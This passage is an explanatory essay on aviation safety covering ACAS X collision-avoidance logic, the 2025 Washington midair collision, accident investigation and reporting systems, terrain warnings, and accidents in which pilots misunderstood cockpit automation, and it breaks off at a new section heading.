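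The engineers assigned a penalty to each undesirable outcome, large for a near collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an alert. They also specified how likely each state is to lead to each other state a second later. These probabilities account for random changes in the other aircraft's vertical speed and for pilots who react quickly, slowly or somewhere in between, whereas TCAS uses a single fixed delay.

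The computer then calculates the expected cost of each possible piece of advice in each state:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total cost of giving advice *a* in state *s*, and *c* is the immediate cost. *P* is the probability that the next state will be *s′*, and the last term is the cost of the best advice from that state on. The sum covers all possible next states.

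The penalty at each moment depends on later penalties, so dynamic programming works backwards from the moment of closest approach. At that point the aircraft have either missed each other or not, so the penalty is known. The computer uses those values to fill in the penalties for states one second earlier, then the second before that, and so on. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer in 2012 and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

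A made-up example shows how the penalties assigned to near collisions and alerts determine the advice. Suppose a near collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an alert has a penalty of 1. If the chance of a near collision without an alert is 1 in 200, the expected penalty for staying silent is 5. If an instruction to climb cuts that chance to 1 in 2,000, its expected penalty is 0.5 plus 1 for the alert, or 1.5, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If the chance without an alert were only 1 in 5,000, the expected penalty for staying silent would be 0.2, which is less than the penalty for an alert, so the system would stay silent.

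In flight, ACAS X can't determine the exact state because its measurements are imperfect. Every second, it averages the table's scores for each possible piece of advice over the states the aircraft might be in, and selects the advice with the best average.

Some results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. Unlike TCAS, the table sometimes recommends waiting when two level aircraft are at nearly the same height, because a few more seconds may show which one will end up higher.

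### Tuning, testing and adoption

The computer finds the best advice for a given set of penalties, but people still had to choose the penalties. According to Katz and colleagues, several of whom worked on ACAS X, choosing them took 15 months of repeatedly adjusting the system and running simulations. The tests included generated encounters, deliberately difficult cases, and more than 100,000 recorded encounters that had triggered TCAS.

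In the 2012 results, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.048, compared with 0.090 for TCAS on the same encounters. It reduced risk by 46% while giving 40% fewer alerts. But ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways. The engineers had not included such approaches in the model, so the table was not optimized for them. A companion function, ACAS Xo, now lets crews use special modes for parallel approaches and for traffic they can see.

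The team flew 279 scripted encounters in two flight test campaigns and found several other faults to correct. A nine-month evaluation across the United States then led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking of other aircraft.

RTCA and its European counterpart published the standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018. ICAO later added it to the international standards in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (December 2021) still called ACAS Xa "forthcoming", and EASA had to propose a rule change before European operators could use it in place of version 7.1. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (April 2025) listed both ACAS Xa and version 7.1 as meeting the European requirement.

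An airline that already has version 7.1 therefore has no obligation to switch. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (Suchy, 2024) counts about 30,000 aircraft worldwide with a collision-avoidance system of this class. Katz and colleagues (October 2025) treat TCAS as the system in general use and expect it to remain long after ACAS X arrives. Probably only a small minority of airliners carry ACAS X in 2026.

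### Whether ACAS X counts as machine learning

The FAA's AI roadmap cites ACAS X as an existing use of AI and describes its logic as "weighted risk models developed through machine learning". This is partly true. Engineers fitted the encounter models to nine months of American radar data with statistical methods that belong to machine learning and used those models to test and tune the system, and nobody wrote the table's entries by hand.

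But ACAS X did not learn its advice from examples, as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. The computer calculated it from probabilities and costs that people had written down, using a method from the 1950s. Given the same inputs, anyone can recompute the table and get the same answer, and an engineer can trace an odd piece of advice to the costs and probabilities behind it. The table also stays fixed in flight. (Researchers have compressed tables for ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, into neural networks, which are much harder to check.)

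ACAS X is better described as "computer-optimised". It does show that regulators will accept safety logic too large for anyone to read line by line, at least when the objective and the model are open to inspection and pilots carry out the advice.

### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an American Eagle regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. It was the first collision involving a jet transport anywhere in nine years.

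The jet had TCAS, and it worked as designed. The crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before the collision, close to the 20-second threshold for that height. They got no instruction to climb because TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, and the aircraft collided at roughly 300 feet. The limit exists because aircraft often pass close to each other harmlessly near airports, and because a manoeuvre at that height could send an aircraft into the ground. Below 1,100 feet, TCAS also stops telling pilots to descend. Katz and colleagues note that the early airline trials led designers to raise the height below which TCAS stays quiet.

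The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, put most of the blame on how the airspace was designed and managed. The causes it named in January 2026 included the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to the approach path, the FAA's failure to review the route or act on warnings, and an overreliance on pilots keeping apart by sight. The helicopter crew had also failed to keep clear of the jet. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet could pass as little as 75 feet below a jet approaching that runway, and this one was flying above that limit.

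TCAS alerts had shown the danger for years. The NTSB found that helicopters near the airport triggered at least one resolution advisory a month from 2011 to 2024. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners there came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. The FAA had access to such data before the accident. It closed the stretch of route near the runway in March 2025, and in January 2026 it issued a rule that made helicopter restrictions around the airport permanent.

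The NTSB also wants more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. It calculated that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require the equipment. In February 2026 the bill narrowly missed the two-thirds majority it needed in the House, where committee leaders backed their own bill, the ALERT Act.

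Katz and colleagues see the accident as a reason to finish ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters. It can tell pilots to turn as well as to climb or descend, which should make it more useful near the ground. But it would help in a similar accident only if its designers let it give instructions at 300 feet. They would then have to deal with the false alarms that are why TCAS is silenced at that height.

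## How accidents and incidents are turned into changes

The alerts that helicopters set off near Washington were a warning that nobody acted on until 67 people had died. Usually, somebody notices a failure, investigators work out the cause and recommend a change, a regulator or manufacturer makes it, and later data show whether it helped. Much of the American process goes back to an earlier crash near Washington.

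On 1 December 1974 TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport in cloud. Its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Before the investigators issued their final report, the FAA ordered airlines to install ground-proximity warning equipment and called for an incident reporting system, according to Flight Safety Foundation.

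### Investigation without blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind ICAO, sets out how countries investigate accidents. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* stresses that the only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and that investigators don't apportion blame or liability. Pilots and mechanics have less reason to hide their mistakes from people who aren't trying to punish them. (Police and courts can still run their own inquiries.)

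The country where the accident happened normally leads, through an authority independent of its aviation regulator. Independence matters because the regulator may be part of the cause, as the NTSB found in the Washington collision. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) gives the main steps:

1. The country notifies the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and in most cases ICAO. Each of those states may send a representative with technical advisers.
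2. Within 30 days, the investigators should publish the facts established so far if the accident has drawn wide public attention.
3. They send a draft final report to the participating states, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The investigators should append any comments they reject.
4. They publish the final report, with causes and recommendations, within twelve months if possible. Otherwise they issue a progress statement on every anniversary.

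The recommendations aren't binding. If a design is unsafe, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, as it did for the faulty software on the 777 and the A320. To require new equipment across many aircraft types, the FAA usually has to make a new operating rule, which involves publishing a proposal, estimating the costs and answering objections. Airlines can also change their training or procedures without being told to.

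### Recorders, reports and shared data

After a crash, investigators look first for two recorders in cases built to survive impact, fire and deep water. One stores measurements such as airspeed and control positions, and the other stores sound from the cockpit. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX whose voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and the recording of the event was overwritten before anyone switched the recorder off. Congress voted that year to require voice recorders that keep 25 hours.

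Flight recorders capture what an aircraft did, but often not what the crew misunderstood. Pilots can explain that through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish pilots. NASA's analysts remove anything that identifies the person reporting, add the most useful reports to a public database and alert whoever can fix the problem.

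The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and sent 36 alerts. Its reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight.

A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days normally avoids a fine or a licence suspension, though the FAA can still put the violation on record. This immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, nor does it cover pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

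Airlines also download recorder data from ordinary flights and search it for signs of trouble. In *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate*, Weener (1992) gives an early example in which one airline found 265 approaches outside its limits in data from 2,100 flights. Pilots would probably have reported no more than a few of these. Weener, who headed safety engineering at Boeing, noted that few airlines yet did such monitoring and that it needed safeguards against punitive use. ICAO has required it for large airliners since 2005, but it remains voluntary in the United States.

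An airline that gets many terrain warnings at one airport can't tell from its own data whether the fault lies with its pilots or the approach. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a US programme launched in 2007, lets it compare its rates of terrain warnings and TCAS advisories with those of other operators. The research organisation MITRE acts as a trusted intermediary between the airlines and the FAA, according to SKYbrary's article *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that the programme had 45 airlines and 15 business operators as members by August 2015.

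### Ground-proximity warning

In controlled flight into terrain, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually without realising the ground is there. The engineer Don Bateman led the development of the ground-proximity warning system (GPWS), which uses the radio altimeter to detect when the ground is getting closer too quickly.

Weener reports that US airlines had several such accidents a year until 1975, when the FAA's order took effect. The number then fell to zero and stayed there until shortly before he wrote, when there were several more. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, found no comparable fall worldwide and suspected that some countries weren't enforcing the international standard. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) cites a Dutch study of 156 terrain accidents from 1988 to 1994, in which 75% of the aircraft had no GPWS. This also suggests that GPWS prevented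 accidents, though how strongly depends on how many flights lacked it.

The FAA at first left out smaller turboprops because it believed they responded quickly enough for pilots to recover. Later accidents showed otherwise, and in 1992 the agency extended the requirement to turboprops with ten or more passenger seats.

GPWS had two main weaknesses. Early versions gave so many false alarms that pilots habitually checked their instruments before pulling up, when they often had only a few seconds to react. And a radio altimeter measures only the height above the ground directly below, so it gives little warning of a steep mountain ahead. In December 1995 the GPWS on an American Airlines 757 worked but gave its warning too late, and the plane hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people.

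By then Bateman's team was developing a version that compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain. At 240 knots an aircraft covers four nautical miles a minute, so a warning one minute ahead requires data on terrain four miles away, which the map provides. Such equipment is called a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS).

After the Cali crash, the NTSB recommended that the FAA evaluate new terrain warning equipment and, if it worked, require it on all airliners. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) describes two studies of accidents between 1985 and 1995, which concluded that the equipment could have prevented 95% to 100% of them. The resulting rule gave airlines until March 2005 to fit it to existing aircraft. *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006), the FAA's final report on the project, found that no US-registered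 aeroplane with TAWS had yet had such an accident.

Airbus reports that the worldwide rate of fatal terrain accidents in airline jets fell 94% over the last 20 years, while the share of flights with TAWS and a flight-management system rose from 68% to 99%. If all of these accidents had involved aircraft without this equipment, that change would have cut the rate by about 97%. The comparison is a bit rough, because airlines that were slow to buy the equipment probably differed in other ways, and Airbus gives some of the credit to better navigation displays. Even so, few safety measures have such strong evidence behind them.

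Terrain warnings still depend on the pilots to respond. In 2010 an Airblue A321 flew into hills near Islamabad despite repeated terrain warnings, and all 152 people on board died. NBAA, which represents American business aviation, describes crews' response rates to such warnings as generally quite poor. Some fighter aircraft now pull up by themselves if the pilot doesn't react. Young cites a US Air Force estimate that this has saved at least 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

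### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. In 1997 the FAA, NASA, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to work out how to achieve that cut. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, describes the team's method in AeroSafety World (2007).

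CAST began with terrain accidents, approach and landing accidents, and loss of control. For terrain accidents, specialists took ten well-documented cases, reconstructed the sequence of events in each, and proposed 106 measures that might have interrupted one of those sequences. A second group considered whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public, and whether it could avoid a long rulemaking. Teams working on five types of accident proposed more than 640 measures in total. By 2007, CAST had reduced these and some later proposals to 65 projects and completed 40 of them.

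To set priorities, analysts weighted past accidents by severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each one. For example, if a measure would have prevented an accident 60% of the time and 90% of the fleet has adopted it, it removes 54% of that accident's weight. CAST added up these estimates and calculated that its projects had removed 73% of the risk by late 2007. It put their cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from avoided accidents at more than $670 million a year.

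The better-known figure is 83%. *CAST Safety Enhancements*, a SKYbrary page, attributes an 83% fall in the fatality rate to the team's measures. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* more cautiously attributes an 83% fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008 to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The 83% is therefore a measured fall with several causes, whereas the 73% is a modelled effect of the projects.

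Barnett's figures allow a crude check. The risk to passengers worldwide had been halving every decade since long before CAST existed. If American risk would have halved anyway, something else must have cut the remaining half by about two-thirds to reach 83%. That isn't far from CAST's own estimate, but there are reasons to treat it as a ceiling:

- The people who designed the measures also helped to score them.
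- The 1990s had included an unusually bad run of accidents, so some improvement was likely without any intervention.
- CAST counted TAWS among its projects, although the NTSB had recommended it before CAST existed.

China and other countries adopted some of CAST's measures, so the worldwide trend includes part of its effect. CAST probably deserves a good share of the credit, but nobody has separated its effect from those of other causes.

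### Where the process falls short

Regulators can decline a recommendation or take years to accept it. The NTSB asked for GPWS on corporate jets after a crash in 1991. The FAA still had not required it in 1994, when a Learjet crashed near Dulles, killing 12 people, and the NTSB asked again. The FAA issued a rule covering such aircraft in 2000. In 2006, after a helicopter crash killed ten people in the Gulf of Mexico, the NTSB recommended TAWS for all turbine helicopters with six or more passenger seats. The FAA worried about false alarms at the low heights where helicopters fly, and in 2014 it required the equipment only for air ambulances.

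Many accident investigations have not produced a public final report. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 551 airliner accidents from 2020 to 2024, about 59 of them fatal. Airways magazine, summarising the report, says that investigators had released final reports on only about 58% of all the accidents and 41% of the fatal ones, although nearly all were past the twelve-month target for a final report. According to ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest*, ICAO has also tightened Annex 13's provisions on conflicts of interest, after recent suspected attacks on aircraft raised doubts about whether investigators could work independently.

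Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people kept quiet. A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports from its member operators dropping from 210 in January to 146 in June. The review gives the season, safer flying and lower participation as possible reasons.

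As flying gets safer, there are fewer accidents to learn from. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 fatal or aircraft-destroying accidents on US airlines in 23 years, fewer than three a year, spread over 14 categories. If one kind of accident happens every five years on average, the rule of three implies that it would take 15 years without another one after a fix to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Analysts therefore rely on warning signs such as unstable approaches and terrain alerts, which are plentiful, but a fall in these is only indirect evidence that crashes have become less likely.

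In 2025 people in the industry also began to worry about the institutions themselves. The FAA dismissed about 400 probationary employees that February. The transportation secretary said none held critical safety jobs, while a union representing many of them said their work supported safety. In May the White House removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. A month later some pilots feared cuts to ASRS when NASA asked for public comments on it, but Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reported assurances that the review was routine. ASRS received about 11,000 reports a month in the first half of 2025. The February 2026 figure is lower, but one short month is weak evidence of a decline.

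## Accidents in which crews and automation worked against each other

Unlike a terrain warning, which tells pilots plainly what to do, most cockpit automation works silently, and pilots have to follow it from small displays and their memory of which buttons they pressed. If they misunderstand what it is doing, they can end up working against it. Six accidents between 1972 and 2013, which killed 692 people, show how this happens. In five of them, the crew was wrong about what the automation was doing. In the sixth, the automation disconnected and left the flying to pilots who weren't ready.

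### An autopilot that stopped holding altitude

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a four-month-old Lockheed L-1011, was about to land at Miami when the green light confirming that the nose wheel was down did not come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, switched on the autopilot and tried to fix the light. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973), a push of 15 to 20 pounds on the control wheel was enough to stop the autopilot holding altitude. It would then hold the angle of the nose instead, and the only signs were that a light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared. The captain may have bumped the control wheel as he turned to send the flight engineer below to check the nose wheel.

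In this mode the aircraft descended whenever someone reduced power. The pilots did so several times in the last 160 seconds, probably to keep the speed down, while trusting the autopilot to hold the altitude. A half-second chime sounded when they were 250 feet too low, and nobody reacted. A controller saw on his radar that the aircraft was at 900 feet. He asked how things were going but didn't mention the altitude, because radar altitude readings were often briefly wrong. Five seconds before the crash, the first officer asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board. The green light had failed because both its bulbs had burned out.

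The designers assumed that one pilot would always be watching the instruments. Pilots told the NTSB that they depended on the autopilot more than anyone had expected when it was designed and certified. Eastern's rules kept its pilots from using the mode that the autopilot had switched to, so they had little experience with it. The board urged the FAA to speed up its work on ground-proximity warnings, which became compulsory only after the TWA crash two years later. It also asked for procedures to help controllers warn crews, and the FAA later added an automatic low-altitude alert to controllers' radar.

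### Confusion over modes

An autopilot's mode determines what it holds constant, such as altitude or rate of descent. The same knob can do different things in different modes, so a pilot who is wrong about the mode can give a wrong command without noticing.

On the early A320, one knob set either the angle of descent or the vertical speed. On 20 January 1992, the crew of Air Inter flight 148 was approaching Strasbourg and meant to descend at 3.3 degrees. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the autopilot instead flew the aircraft down at 3,300 feet per minute, which the display would have shown as "-33". The University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* gives the normal descent rate as 800 feet per minute. The aircraft hit a mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at 4,300 feet, and 87 of the 96 people on board died.

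Investigators never established that the crew had picked the wrong mode and couldn't rule out a fault in the control unit. They still thought the design of the controls could have contributed, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (2022) records that by 20 February 1992 French officials had warned airlines about confusing the two modes. The Commission also recommended showing the chosen value on the main flight display and in unambiguous units. Airbus changed the control panel to show vertical speed in full, as "-3300".

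China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, was approaching Nagoya on 26 April 1994 with the first officer flying by hand. He accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which is on the thrust levers. The captain noticed and told him to cancel it, but the go-around mode stayed on. The crew then engaged both autopilots, which began trying to climb while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to land. The NTSB (1994) described the contest in a letter to the FAA:

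1. The first officer's push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, to lower the nose.
2. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole tailplane to raise the nose, and reached the limit of its travel in 18 seconds. It made almost no sound.
3. The aircraft went on descending until engine power increased. The extra thrust also raised the nose, and the elevators could no longer hold it down.
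4. The nose rose to 52 degrees, the speed fell to 78 knots, and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

A push of about 33 pounds would have disconnected the autopilot above 1,500 feet, but below that height no amount of force would disconnect it in the landing and go-around modes. The design relied on pilots to follow the manual, which told them not to fight the autopilot. Boeing and Douglas autopilots had several ways of disconnecting when a pilot resisted them, at any height. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) found that neither pilot properly understood the mode change or what overriding the autopilot would do, and partly blamed unclear descriptions in Airbus's manual.

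Asiana flight 214 crashed after its pilots became confused about the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to keep the chosen speed. On 6 July 2013 the Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco in clear weather. According to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the pilot selected a mode that he expected to bring the aircraft down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because the target altitude set on the panel was above it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that it was no longer controlling speed.

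According to the NTSB, the 777 should have been approaching at 137 knots, but it had slowed to 110 by the time the instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet. It hit a seawall, and three passengers died. The autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots if both flight directors (the steering guides on the pilots' displays) had been off at the same time, but the pilots turned each one off while the other was on.

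The NTSB primarily blamed the crew's handling and monitoring, and listed the system's complexity and poor documentation as contributing factors. The Asiana pilot had misunderstood the system, and FlightGlobal reports that an FAA test pilot flying the 787, which has a similar autothrottle, had told investigators that he didn't understand the feature either.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked the FAA to require better training, review how the 777 controls its speed, and have specialists design an alert for aircraft that are both slow and close to the ground. The Avionics Systems Harmonization Working Group's *Low Energy Alerting* (2021) proposed a rule for such an alert, but only for new aircraft designs. The group had reported on low-speed alerts in 2011 and 2013, but no operating requirement had followed.

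### A false height reading

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 when its left radio altimeter began reading −8 feet. The altimeter didn't flag the reading as an error, so the autothrottle used it. At just under 2,000 feet, the autothrottle reduced power to idle, as it normally does below 27 feet for the landing. The autopilot, which was using the correct height from the right altimeter, kept raising the nose to stay on the path to the runway as the aircraft slowed.

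The crew had seen the odd reading but could not have known what it would affect, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010). Controllers had also brought the aircraft onto the approach from above, so the pilots expected low power while it slowed and descended. Their displays showed "RETARD", but the human-factors specialist Dekker (2023) points out that no cockpit indication was unique to the landing mode.

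The stall warning went off at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still engaged, pulled the levers back. The levers weren't fully forward until nine seconds after the warning began, and by then the aircraft had stalled about 350 feet above the ground. Nine of the 135 people on board died. Existing rules didn't require pilots to practice recovering from a near-stall regularly, and the Dutch Safety Board recommended adding that requirement. It also asked Boeing and the regulators to consider an audible low-speed warning. In each of the two later 737 MAX accidents, a false reading from a single sensor set off the events that led to the crash.

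### A sudden handover

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at night on 1 June 2009 when its airspeed readings began to disagree. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators' finding that ice crystals had probably blocked the airspeed probes. The speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, which has no stall protection. The captain was on a rest break, so the two co-pilots had to fly by hand. Neither had practised flying at high altitude without reliable airspeed readings.

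The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. AeroSafety World (2012) says the crew may have thought the stall warnings were false, or mistaken the shaking of the airframe for a sign of flying too fast. The computers treated measurements below 60 knots as invalid, so the stall warning stopped when the stall was at its worst and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

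Designers had assumed that a crew who lost their airspeed readings would recognise the problem and follow a memorised procedure. The investigators made 41 recommendations. Within three months of the crash, EASA ordered airlines to replace that type of probe. In 2013 the FAA required US airlines to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls, but gave them until 2019 to do so.

### Hazards that people already knew about

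In four of the six accidents, a remedy existed but was missing from the aircraft.

| Accident | Earlier warning | Remedy | On the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air Inter 148 | Terrain accidents since before the 1970s | Ground-proximity warning system | Air Inter had not fitted it |
| China Airlines 140 | An Airbus A310 nearly stalled near Moscow in 1991 while its crew fought the autopilot | Software that let pilots override the autopilot above 400 feet, issued in June 1993 | China Airlines had not installed it |
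| Turkish 1951 | Boeing discussed two similar cases in 2004 | Software that compared the two altimeters, on new aircraft from 2006 | It did not work with this aircraft's autothrottle |
| Air France 447 | Known icing of the airspeed probes | Modified probes | Replacement had begun, but not on this aircraft |

The China Airlines case is the clearest, because the crew was pushing on the wheel at about 1,000 feet and the new software would have let them disconnect the autopilot by doing so. Airbus had classed the change as "recommended", and the French regulator hadn't ordered it. After the accident, China Airlines finished installing the software in just over four months. The French regulator later gave operators 24 months to make the change, and the FAA gave them 60 days.

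Boeing's decision on the 737 altimeters is easier to defend. Company records published by the Dutch Safety Board show seven reports from 1999 to 2008 of the autothrottle entering its landing mode because of a false height reading. The fleet flew about 44 million hours in that time, which is about one report per six million hours. If Boeing had graded the failure as catastrophic, that rate would have been about 160 times the limit. Boeing concluded instead that there was no safety problem, because pilots had enough warnings to step in and land safely, as they did every time until 2009.

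The reports also understated the problem because crews often didn't write up faults that mechanics couldn't reproduce. Boeing estimated that altimeters on 737s gave a false height without a failure warning 456 times in 2008. Tests after the crash showed that the comparison software couldn't always prevent the fault.

Probe icing was also a known deficiency. EASA had recognised how serious it could be but decided not to make the new probes mandatory, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. In the Asiana case, KQED reports that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the autothrottle's behaviour before the crash, but no modification was available to install.

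### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can leave people with a harder job. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but also about aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must now also watch the equipment and take over when it fails.

People are bad at both monitoring automation and taking over from it. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for much more than half an hour. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and operators usually have to do it when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as the Turkish aircraft's autopilot did by raising the nose. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful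 automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

An alarm doesn't fully solve the monitoring problem, because somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. An operator also can't easily check a computer that makes decisions faster, or from more data, than a person can. Bainbridge wanted designers to plan for the operator's role from the beginning, rather than to automate less. Her plan included regular manual practice, simulators and displays that show what the system is doing.

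### What reviews and experiments found

After the Nagoya crash, the FAA set up a team to study how crews work with modern cockpits. In its 1996 report, the team found that pilots of aircraft from several manufacturers had trouble keeping track of the automation's modes and the flight path. It traced these problems to a combination of design, training and regulation, and made 51 recommendations.

In 2013, the FAA published a second review, by a joint government and industry group that studied 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and observations from more than 9,000 ordinary flights. The group still found mode confusion, and it found that some pilots relied too heavily on automation and were reluctant to take over. According to the Associated Press, which obtained a draft in 2011, pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with the automated controls in more than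 60% of the accidents. This figure can't show whether automation makes flying riskier, because it leaves out the flights on which automation prevented an accident.

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner of NASA and three colleagues tested which skills pilots lose. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation the pilots could use, in routine and non-routine situations. Most pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

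The study tested only 16 pilots, too few to show how common such problems are. A larger German study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) found that hand-flying skills suffer too. In it, 126 airline pilots flew an ILS approach by hand without the usual steering guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Long-haul and short-haul pilots fly different aircraft, which could explain some of the gap. The two results are compatible, since a pilot can fly less precisely and still fly safely. Casner's result is probably more relevant to an accident like Air France 447, in which the crew never worked out that the aircraft had stalled.

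### Whether automation prevented more accidents than it caused

Boeing responded to the NTSB's criticism of the 777 by citing its safety record. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the company said crews on several models had used the system for more than 200 million flight hours and 55 million safe landings. That is strong evidence that the system rarely leads to a crash, but it doesn't show how often other pilots misunderstood the autothrottle and noticed in time, or whether a simpler design would have done even better.

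The records of terrain warnings and envelope protection favour automation, though other improvements may also have contributed. Flying also became much safer overall while computerised cockpits replaced older ones almost everywhere, so the new kinds of accident were too rare to cancel out the improvement, whatever caused it.

So the reply is very probably right about the total. But that doesn't justify particular designs, since the A300's autopilot could have been designed to disconnect under a 33-pound push and been just as useful. According to WGBH's *NTSB* (2014), Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, said after the Asiana investigation that designers trying to compensate for unreliable humans had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types". The 2013 review also reports that pilots frequently deal with equipment faults and other risks before they cause harm, and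 that the aviation system relies on this. Accident statistics don't count these cases, so they make the automation look more self-sufficient than it is.

### Flying with fewer pilots

This matters for a proposal to have one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. Its supporters call it extended minimum-crew operations. Airlines now carry a third or fourth pilot on long flights so that two can always be on duty. Under the proposal, some of those flights could operate with only two pilots in total. Manufacturers argued that cruise is the quietest part of a flight and that new automation could help a lone pilot handle emergencies.

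EASA commissioned a study of the idea from a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The group concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty. It was concerned about a lone pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of a colleague to catch mistakes, how long a resting pilot needs after waking to think clearly, and even toilet breaks. EASA then turned to research on "smart cockpits", and wants to evaluate their new technology first with two pilots on duty. As of 2026, airlines still fly with two pilots.

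The Air France accident shows how little time a resting pilot may have to return and help. The captain was back in the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the aircraft had already stalled. The two pilots on duty didn't save it, so having a second pilot doesn't guarantee safety. But a lone pilot who misread the situation the same way would have had nobody to question that reading.

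## Whether tests or service experience made airliners reliable

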